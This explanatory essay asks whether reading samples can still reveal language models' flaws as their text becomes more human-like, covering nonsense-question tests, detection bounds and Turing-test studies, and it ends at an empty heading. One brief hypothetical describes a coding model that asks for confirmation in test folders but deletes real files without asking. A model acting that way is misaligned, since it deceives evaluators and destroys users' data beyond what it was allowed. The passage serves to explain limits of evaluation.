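# Whether sampling will go on revealing language models and their flaws as their text becomes more human-like

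## What sampling from a language model can and cannot show

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by repeatedly picking a word according to these probabilities. People have mostly found the flaws in such models by typing something in and looking for mistakes in the output. This is sampling-based probing, which means judging a model by the texts it produces, without examining its probabilities or internal states.

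Reading samples from language models worked well when their mistakes were obvious. But as model text becomes more like human writing, readers can catch less in it. If they find no mistakes, that can mean either that the flaws are gone or that readers can no longer find them.

### From probabilities to text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole text:

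$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over texts. A sample is one text drawn from that distribution. To produce it, a program starts with the user's prompt, picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Each token depends on the text before it, so one silly answer early in a session makes further silly answers more likely.

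Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T=1$, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and by convention $T=0$ means always choosing the most likely token.

Testing a model at temperature 0 can be badly misleading, even though it seems fair because it removes luck. Suppose a model puts 30% on a wrong answer and 10% on each of seven wordings of the right one, each starting with a different token. At temperature 0 it prints the wrong answer every time, although most samples at temperature 1 would be right. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* reported that this had happened with some of GPT-3's widely shared errors.

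A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Companies usually train it further, on instructions, ratings or rewards, to act as an assistant, and the result is called a post-trained model. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was a base model, so it continued whatever document it was given. If the document looked like a quiz in which every question gets a straight answer, GPT-3 was likely to answer the next question the same way, whatever the question was.

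Training a base model means lowering its log loss, the average surprise at text it has to predict:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes how a language model's samples improve as its prediction error falls, using figures he calls illustrative. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers it to around 5, and learning spelling and plurals lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the samples sound human for a few sentences. People who guess the next letter get to about 0.7.

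His example of a remaining error is a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that picks "he" or "she" with equal probability loses only one bit on the choice, or about 0.014 bits for each of the sentence's 73 characters. Later errors, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences on, add even less to the loss. As the loss falls, the errors that a reader would notice become rarer.

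### How many eyes does the sun have?

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Lacker used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers, and added his own questions. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but also that the sun and a blade of grass each have one, and that there are three bonks in a quoit. When asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to object that a question is nonsense, and he advised judges in Turing tests to include such questions. He also warned that a different prompt can change the behaviour drastically, and noted that his contained no example of a nonsense question.

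The different prompt came from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. It opened by describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. Arram Sabeti tested it at greater length in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, and he looked at the token probabilities as well as the text. For the question about bonks in a quoit, "yo" had a probability of 35.91% and the runner-up, "A", had 17.50%. When he forced the "A", GPT-3 answered that a quoit has two bonks. So at temperature 0 GPT-3 rejected the question every time, but at temperature 1 about one sample in six would have started with "A", and a single sample could have shown GPT-3 either rejecting the question or answering it.

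Sabeti ran the rest at temperature 0, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 sorted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones correctly. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions concerned things it could not have known, such as Larry Page's Gmail password. The count of 29 is slightly high because it includes a question about how a hard drive works, which GPT-3 rejected at first. Sabeti noticed that both "how" questions among his examples were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the corrected answer.

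The dispute resumed in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions as a sign that it did not understand the concepts in them. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong user called rictic replied with the "yo be real" trick, in which the prompt tells GPT-3 to give that response to nonsense questions. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the trick separated ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He tested a prompt that allowed GPT-3 to answer the question, say "I don't know" or say "yo be real". GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, which is a meaningful question, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample,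 but was certainly not reliable.

The sharpest objection to the trick, from a commenter under rictic's post, is that announcing that some questions will be nonsense makes nonsense much easier to spot. The commenter guessed that the chance of nonsense is 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and 1 in 3 with it. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a reasoner who starts from 1 in 3 needs evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of 8, while one who starts from 1 in 10,000 needs a factor of about 40,000. Crude cues, like words from two distant fields in one sentence, might provide a factor of 8 but won't provide 40,000.

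I would be a mistake to file all this under history, because nonsense questions still catch models out.

 

Models from every vendor accepted the nonsense prompts in BullshitBench at least half the time until late 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's Claude models then began to push back more than 90% of the time, while GPT and Gemini models did so less often. In May 2026, *BullshitBench v2*, by the benchmark's maintainer, petergpt, recorded clear pushback from GPT-5.5 chat on 34 of 100 questions and a partial challenge on 39. Small models can do far worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a phone-sized model and found that it gave confident made-up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, but declined to answer only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

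### Presence and absence

On 17 July 2020, during the first round of the dispute, Gwern posted a reminder to GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so "the failure was mine". This is one user's experience, and he gave no count, but the argument doesn't depend on it. One success shows that a model can do a task, because that claim requires only that some prompt and settings produce the right answer. Showing that the model can't do it would mean ruling out every prompt and setting, which no list of failures can do.

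*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides a more controlled demonstration, using the model Minerva-7B. It tested 25 facts with five ways of slipping a matching falsehood into the question, keeping the fact and the question the same each time. Minerva-7B got 18 of the 25 facts wrong under the "presupposed falsehood" framing and 3 wrong under the "false premise" framing. A tester who had tried only the first framing would have greatly underestimated what the model knew. In most of the errors, the true answer was readable in the model's internal activations.

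Even a success proves that a model has an ability only if luck is an unlikely explanation and the prompt hasn't given the answer away. A program that guesses at random among ten options will pick the right one at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

One bad sample proves that a model fails under that prompt and those settings, but good samples, however many, don't prove that no other prompt, setting or unlucky draw would bring out a failure. Marcus and Davis (2020), who were critics of GPT-3, found major problems with it in a small set of examples and acknowledged that there might be more serious ones they had had no chance to discern. Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model may likewise have an unwelcome capacity for goal-directed behaviour even if its samples show none.

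On this view, Lacker and Cammarata were both right. GPT-3's answer that the sun has one eye showed a real deficiency under OpenAI's suggested prompt, and any product built on that prompt would have had the same deficiency. But the answer was weak evidence that GPT-3 had no information about which questions make sense.

### Human-like, correct, flawless

A reader of a sample may want to know whether a person could have written it, whether it is true, or whether the model that produced it has flaws. The answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others more often than one might expect.

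GPT-3 failed to recognize only one nonsense question in Sabeti's test, which asked for the volume of a square, and it answered with a formula. People make this mistake too, and Sabeti found the same question on the website Quora, so a judge could not have used the answer to tell GPT-3 from a person. A perfect imitator of human writing would make only errors that people also make, and just as often. If one writer in twenty gets a date wrong, so will one sample in twenty, and comparing the samples with human text cannot expose the error, because the human text contains it.

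Scoring text by its similarity to human writing can even reward such errors. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes scores that measure overlap with a human-written reference text. In some datasets, the human writers had added claims that the source table didn't support, and models received credit for adding similar ones.

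A model can also give itself away by being better than people. Lacker thought GPT-3 was above human level on obscure trivia. A stranger who can correctly answer such questions on every subject, from the city in the northwest corner of Ohio to the man Capablanca beat for the world chess title, is probably not a person. How human-like a model's text seems also depends on the settings used to generate it. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) point out in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* that many programs for judging whether a person or a model wrote a text have near-perfect scores, but that these scores typically assume fixed generation settings.

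A language model could match the human log loss of 0.7 bits and still write differently from any human author, because that score measures how well people guess what other people write, and they guess imperfectly. *The Scaling Hypothesis* shows a similar confusion when it treats a model that reaches this score as one whose text nobody could tell from a person's.

Correct samples also don't show that a model is flawless. Lacker asked GPT-3 who won the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023, all still in the future, and it answered the New York Yankees each time. Each answer is unremarkable as a guess, and the habit is visible only across all three. Gehrmann and colleagues make a related distinction between selecting the best of several models and characterising how good that model is. They argue that most evaluation techniques do the first, but only the second reveals crucial problems.

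### Four ways in which samples fall silent

The most obvious limit on what sampling can show is convergence on human text. As the total variation distance between model text and human text (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap) shrinks, samples contain less that a person wouldn't have written, and the remaining flaws are ones people share. Few readers will think a model is faulty if it repeats a popular myth about swimming after meals as often as people do.

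Sampling can miss a rare failure even if it would be obvious to anyone who read it. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a tester who reads 1,000 of them has a 99% chance of never seeing it do so. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would give dangerous advice in about 100 of them.

Samples can also accurately show how a model behaves in a test but mislead about its behavior in actual use. For example, a coding model might ask for confirmation before deleting files in a folder that looks like an exercise, but delete files in a company's real folders without asking. If the tester used only exercise folders, the transcripts would be genuine but would not show the deletions made without confirmation.

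Finally, a sample may contain a flaw that the reader can see but not recognize, such as a false step deep in a long proof. This can also happen with ordinary questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports on five models answering real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The models answered those questions as fluently as the others, and their confidence separated the two groups barely better than chance. A person who asks such a question usually believes the assumption, and the answer gives no hint that it is false.

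## How much text it takes to tell a model from a person

The more closely a model imitates human writing, the more text a reader needs to tell the two apart. Statistics gives the smallest possible error for anyone judging a single text, and a rough formula for how much text a judge must read to be fairly sure. Both apply to a judge who knows exactly how people and the model write, so real readers will do worse.

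### The best possible detector

A detector is a program, or a prompted language model, that judges whether a person or a model wrote a text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works out how well the best one could do. He treats human and model writing as two lotteries over all possible texts. People produce text $x$ with probability $P_H(x)$, the model produces it with probability $P_M(x)$, and both lotteries are equally likely to have supplied the text. A detector that knows all these probabilities should name whichever source is more likely to produce $x$. It is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote it, so each text adds half of the smaller probability to the error. Adding this up over all texts gives the smallest error that any detector can achieve:

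$$R_{\text{best}}=\frac12\sum_x \min\{P_H(x),P_M(x)\}=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions, and the total variation distance, TV, is 1 minus the overlap. For example, suppose only three texts exist:

| Text | Probability for people | Probability for the model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% |

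The overlap is 90%, so TV is 0.1 and the best detector is wrong 45% of the time. That is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and no program could do better, because one text contains no more information about its source. The error could be zero only if TV were 1, meaning that people never write anything the model might write. A single line that both could write, such as "Thank you for your email", rules this out.

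The formula assumes that half of all texts come from the model. When model texts are rare, most flagged texts are human, even with a good detector. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 essays, where a model wrote 100 of them and a detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. The detector flags 95 of the model's essays and 495 of the human ones, so a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being the model's.

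Researchers often report a detector's quality as its AUROC. Most detectors score each text and flag it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold the user chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more model texts but also flags more human ones. The ROC curve plots the share of model texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate) at every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a random model text scores higher than a random human text, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

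Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on this number:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The proof starts with any set of texts. The model's probability of producing one of them exceeds people's by at most TV. The texts that a detector flags are such a set, so the share of model texts it catches is at most its false-positive rate plus TV. If TV is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, for instance, no detector can catch more than 11% of model texts. The ceiling is the area under the highest curve that this rule allows.

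The ceiling on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595 for a TV of 0.1, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 for a TV of 0.5. Even the best detector may score below the ceiling. In the three-text example, the highest possible AUROC is 0.575.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models improve, because better imitation of human writing reduces the total variation distance (TV) between model and human text. They add that someone could train a model to copy the writing of a particular group. Their evidence that more advanced models have a smaller TV comes from simulations and estimates, and they acknowledge that TV is hard to estimate from a limited number of texts.

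### More samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this result is too pessimistic, because a judge often has more than one text. Their example is a suspected Twitter bot with hundreds of public posts. If the posts are independent, a judge can treat $n$ of them as one large observation. The total variation distance between $n$ human posts and $n$ model posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, unless the two distributions are identical. With enough samples, a judge can therefore detect any fixed gap, however small.

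Their theorem covers how many samples this takes. If the TV for a single text is $\delta$ and the judge wants an AUROC of $\epsilon$, the number is

$$n=\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least on the order of" and leaves out a constant factor. Halving the gap quadruples the number. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey of the field, describe the number as growing exponentially with the overlap, but the formula they print grows only with the square of $1/\delta$.

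The number of texts needed also depends on how the model's writing differs from people's. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do in 90% of its texts, but each of the others contains something no person would write. Its TV is 0.1. The chance that 22 texts contain no such giveaway is $0.9^{22}$, or about 10%, so 22 texts are enough to catch the model 90% of the time. If only one text in 100 contains a giveaway, the judge needs about 230. For this kind of difference, the number of texts needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV.

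Suppose instead that 55% of the model's texts open with a question, compared with 45% of people's, with no other difference. TV is again 0.1, but no single text can identify the source, so the judge has to count how many texts open with a question. The expected difference between the two counts grows with $n$, while the random scatter in each count grows only with $\sqrt n$. The judge needs about 164 texts to be right 90% of the time. If the shares are 50.5% and 49.5%, the judge needs about 16,400, so the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV².

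Other differences fall roughly between these two. A judge needs at least on the order of 1/TV texts to be reliably right, because each extra text adds at most TV to the total distance, and on the order of 1/TV² texts are always enough. The theorem is best read as describing the worst case, since a rare giveaway can be detected with fewer texts than the theorem specifies.

When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple word-based classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. Ready-made detectors went from around 50% to 90% as they received more text, including when the text came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their estimate of the best possible AUROC is less convincing. It rises from 58% to 97% when they compare six-word sequences instead of single words, but they used only 500 human passages and 500 by GPT-2. Most six-word sequences occur only once in so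 little text, so two sets of human passages would look very different too.

All this helps someone testing a model, because they can draw as many independent samples as the budget allows. A teacher who has only one essay to judge is in a much worse position.

A longer essay may not help the teacher, either, because the parts of one text aren't independent. Suppose the model uses British spelling in 60% of its essays and people use it in 50% of theirs. Each essay keeps to one spelling, and the essays are otherwise alike. Once the reader has seen "colour" or "color", the rest of the essay gives no more evidence of its source, so TV would still be 0.1 even if the essay ran to a million words. Enough separate essays from the same source would eventually reveal it. Schnell makes the general point that more text can't make the best detector worse, but its error need not approach zero.

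Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples. They sort sentences into groups, such as the topics of a long document, and the number of sentences needed for detection rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence within them. They conclude that detection is still possible for any gap between human and model text. But if all the sentences belong to one strongly dependent group, the term their formula adds for dependence grows at least as fast as the number of sentences, so adding more may never be enough.

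### A judge who reads one token at a time

TV is very hard to measure for real text, but developers routinely measure log loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch connected log loss to the amount of text a judge needs to tell a model from a person, a method they called the Direct Approach. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains the method with a simplified Turing test in which the judge reads a stream of text and asks no questions.

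At each token, the judge works out how much more likely a person was to write it than the model, and multiplies the running odds by that ratio. If "my", "cat" and "is" are two, three and two times as likely from a person, the odds after three words are 12 to 1. The judge stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 in either direction, and is wrong about one time in eleven. Some tokens favour the wrong source, so the odds move up and down while drifting towards the right answer.

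The speed of this drift depends on the model's log loss. On human text, the average logarithm of the ratio, per token, is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{P_H}{P_M}\right]=\mathbb{E}[-\ln P_M]-\mathbb{E}[-\ln P_H]=L-L_\infty$$

Here $L$ is the model's log loss and $L_\infty$ is the entropy of human text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows people's probabilities exactly. Even this predictor is often surprised, because people could have continued most sentences in several ways. The judge has to accumulate $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so the number of tokens needed is roughly

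$$T\approx\frac{\ln 10}{L-L_\infty}$$

Liu estimates a gap of 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At that gap, an ideal judge would need about 16 tokens, or one short sentence, to tell GPT-4's text from a person's. If the gap were half as large, the judge would need about 33 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person draws the same conclusions as the ideal judge, but more slowly by a constant factor. A judge who is ten times slower needs about 164 tokens for a gap of 0.14 nats and 329 for a gap of 0.07. Nobody knows the right factor. An internal poll at Epoch gave a median of 53, with most of the probability between 10 and 290. Liu derived a range of 5 to 14 from an online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. His range is uncertain because the game used several different models and he did not have a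 measured loss for any of them. The gap of 0.14 nats for GPT-4 comes from an estimate of its training compute and from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of other models.

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to use the formula for forecasting. They reasoned that if experts can't tell a model's scientific papers from human ones, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. They acknowledge that a model could be that competent and still be distinguishable, just as a program can excel at Go while playing quite unlike a person. The method can therefore give only an upper limit on the computing power that a competent model needs. Under the Chinchilla law, 100 times more compute roughly doubles the length of text that a model can write before a judge identifies it as a model. Liu calculated that adding enough compute to reach the length of a scientific paper would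 cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

The formula also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that any long stretch of text is typical of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language isn't like this. In the essays with British spelling, for example, all the evidence comes with the first "colour" and later text adds none, so an average per token is misleading.

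### Why a low loss can go with bad samples

Training measures a model on text people wrote. The loss rises sharply if the model gives very little probability to something a person wrote. But if the model gives some probability to text nobody would write, the loss rises only because less probability is left for human text.

A model might imitate people perfectly in nine essays out of ten and write gibberish in the tenth. It would give every human essay 90% of the probability it should, which lowers the essay's log-probability by $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105 nats. For a 1,000-token essay, this is about 0.0001 nats per token. The formula then implies that an ideal judge would need to read some 22,000 tokens, although anyone could recognise the gibberish from its first line.

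Another model might write only flawless, human-like essays but almost never write one kind, say essays about cricket, that makes up a tenth of human essays. If it is a billion times less likely than people to write about cricket, its loss goes up by about 2 nats per essay. That is nearly twenty times the increase from the gibberish, yet no reader would find anything wrong with any single sample.

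Small errors in the probabilities also build up during sampling. If a model puts 0.1% of its probability on absurd tokens at every position, this adds only 0.001 nats per token to its loss. But a sample of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one absurd token. The model must then continue from its own mistake, whereas in training it always continued from text written by people.

Liu's essay does allow for this asymmetry. When the text comes from the model, the drift depends on how badly a person would predict the model, which differs from the training loss. He assumes that the two gaps are about equal once the model is close to human, but they are not equal for the model that sometimes writes gibberish. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised the related objection that a model's output might be nearly indistinguishable from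 a person's most of the time but contain an occasional clear giveaway, like the misshapen hands in some AI-generated pictures. The judge's certainty would then jump far past the threshold instead of approaching it gradually. He also doubted that human judges are simply slow, since they sometimes take evidence for the model as evidence for a person.

### People lose at predicting the next token

A low loss does not guarantee good samples. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that models had become better than people at predicting text while still writing badly.

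In one study, players on a website worked through a passage of web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

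Part of the gap exists because the players weren't used to tokens, which often split words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They note that the reduction could have other causes, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

A correct first guess is also a crude measure, since models learn to give probabilities to all tokens. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities for every word, so in the second experiment 54 players saw passages, each with two possible next tokens, one real and one from GPT-2, and rated how likely each token was. Shlegeris and colleagues used these answers to estimate the players' loss, and again found that people did worse than relatively small models. This estimate is rougher because it rests on only 120 pairs of passage and token and assumes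 that the players answered optimally, which Shlegeris and colleagues call questionable.

GPT-3 was much better than people at guessing the next token of a web page, but it still gave answers that almost no person would give, such as telling Kevin Lacker that the sun has one eye. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning, and that models may have beaten people at prediction partly because they store more general knowledge.

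A model becomes indistinguishable from people when its loss on human text falls to the entropy of that text. This is lower than the loss of any human guesser, because people guess each other's words imperfectly, so a model that only matches the human score can still be told from a person.

### How well the assumptions hold

Nobody can measure that entropy directly. The calculation for GPT-4 takes $L_\infty$ from the Chinchilla law, where it is the value at which the fitted curve would level off with unlimited data and model size. Sempere points out that this constant can only be estimated together with the rest of the curve. The estimate is 1.69 nats per token, which Liu converts to about 0.54 bits per character. The other estimates he collected, from guessing games and file compression, mostly centre on 0.8 bits per character. That is higher by about 0.8 nats per token, nearly six times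 the gap he assigned to GPT-4.

These estimates use different texts, and most of them are upper limits, so they don't prove that 0.54 is too low. But even a much smaller error in that constant would change the result a lot. The ideal judge needs about 16 tokens if the constant is right, about 10 if the true entropy is 0.1 nats per token lower, and about 58 if it is 0.1 nats higher. Finding a firm lower limit is hard in principle, because something that looks random may follow a rule that nobody has noticed. Liu's example is a run of digits from far along in π, which looks unpredictable but has an entropy of zero.

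The token counts are therefore very uncertain, although the rule that half the gap means twice the text holds whatever the entropy is.

A deeper problem is that there is no single distribution of human writing. Schnell argues that the writing of a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth revision and a scientist working in a second language can't plausibly all come from one stable source. Model text also has no single distribution, since it changes with the version, the prompt and the sampling settings. He therefore proposes comparing two families of distributions. A detector for general use has to work for every pairing of a kind of human writing with a kind of model writing, so its error depends on the most similar pair, and excellent results on one pair are little evidence of how it will do on others.

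This affects the optimistic result too. More samples help when the judge knows what the two sources look like, but a large collection of posts might differ from typical human writing either because a model wrote it or because its author is unusual. Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. A model that perfectly matched the whole web would have a gap of zero by the formula, but each sample would seem to come from a different author, so a reader with twenty of its posts could easily tell that they didn't come from one person.

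The theory describes base models, which learn to imitate. Post-training has a different goal, which doesn't require the text to stay close to what people write. An assistant can improve while its distribution moves away from the human one, and its loss on web text no longer indicates how quickly a reader will recognise it. Detectors can measure this effect. Sampling settings also matter, because at temperature 0 even a perfect imitator would answer a question the same way every time, while a crowd of people would give different answers.

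Finally, the formula applies to a reader of finished text, but people who test models ask questions. Schnell shows that each strategy for choosing questions produces one distribution of transcripts for people and another for the model, and that the smallest possible error for each strategy is still (1 − TV)/2. But the questioner can look for the strategy that maximizes TV, and can let each question depend on the previous answers. An adaptive questioner can still follow a fixed list, so the best adaptive strategy is at least as good as the best list and may be much better.

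A model might match people on all ordinary web text and still be easy to identify with a nonsense question like "How many bonks are in a quoit?" These questions hardly ever occur on the web, so mistakes on them add almost nothing to the loss, and a reader of ordinary samples could go a very long time without seeing one. A questioner can ask one right away, but only with some idea of what to ask. If a model differs from people on one topic in 1,000, a questioner who picks topics at random will need about 1,000 questions on average to reach a topic where it differs.

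## How well people recognise model text

In experiments, most questioners make small talk instead of asking questions that could expose a model, and many people who judge finished texts look for the wrong signs. Readers who know model writing well are much better at recognising it.

### Five minutes with two strangers

In the simplest Turing tests, each judge has only one partner. The largest was *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023 in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of those against a model.

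Scores from such tests are easy to misread. Judges also mistake people for machines, so a model's score should be compared with the score for real people rather than with 50% or 100%. In one earlier experiment, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games and correctly identified real people in only 66%, a gap of about 16 points.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) avoided this problem by having each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time. The judge knew that exactly one was human, so guessing would be right half the time. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and they took turns as judges and as human witnesses. Judges had five minutes and could send messages of up to 300 characters. The median game had eight messages.

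Jones and Bergen gave some models a persona prompt, telling them to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Other models got only some background, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, including in a later experiment with 15-minute games.

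| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across all the five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had the persona and 36% of the time when it didn't. They picked GPT-4o, which never received the persona, 21% of the time, but the two GPT-4.5 results show the persona's effect more clearly.

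Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, which is evidence that it did not write like the people it competed with. If it had, judges would have picked it about half the time. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine in 73% of games. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. If the two conversations in a game are treated as independent, that limit implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.27 between conversations with the model and conversations with people.

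Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ in how human they seem, so some real people would beat most others too. That makes 73% a reasonable score for an unusually convincing person, but not for a typical one. They explain the score by arguing that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, and that GPT-4.5 fitted it better than most people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

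### Longer conversations

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 15-minute games. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges still did no better than chance against either model with the persona, although they recognised ELIZA 83% of the time.

The extra time may have helped participants a little. LLaMa scored nine points lower among Prolific participants than in the five-minute games, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4.5, which could be due to the longer games or the change of model.

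In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) removed the time limit and ran the test in Finnish. They expected judges to do well, because models train on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, picked the one they thought was human, and explained why. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games took 30 to 100 minutes.

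Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong, and 3 counted as undecided because the judge was only guessing. The split among the 33 decided verdicts matches chance, but the sample is so small that the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

Segersven and Henttonen asked a model to write the persona prompt, so that the result would depend less on their own skill at prompting. They then added an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human one. This removed a clue that judges might have used, though nobody knows how much difference it made.

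### Imitating a friend

A judge who knows the person being imitated should be harder to fool than a stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge chats with two players, a friend and an impersonator of that friend. To prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", the players must discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

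Ten groups of three friends first played the game without any AI. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing, so any result with a machine has to be compared with this baseline.

Wellyanto and colleagues then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to impersonate the lead author. For each reply, a program searched an archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his chats and added the most relevant passages to the prompt. The prompt also contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who didn't know an AI was playing.

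When the AI competed with one of the author's friends, both pretending to be him, judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they correctly chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. In the rounds he played, the author was handling two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it.

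Judges mostly recognised the AI because it overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in messages with the same format, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat when the author usually saves it for the end. It also didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, and it missed a reference to a bachelor party in New Orleans that the author responded to. Some of these faults may come from the prompt, which included an instruction to stay on topic. But the prompt also included an instruction not to repeat messages, and judges still noticed repetition.

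### Finished texts

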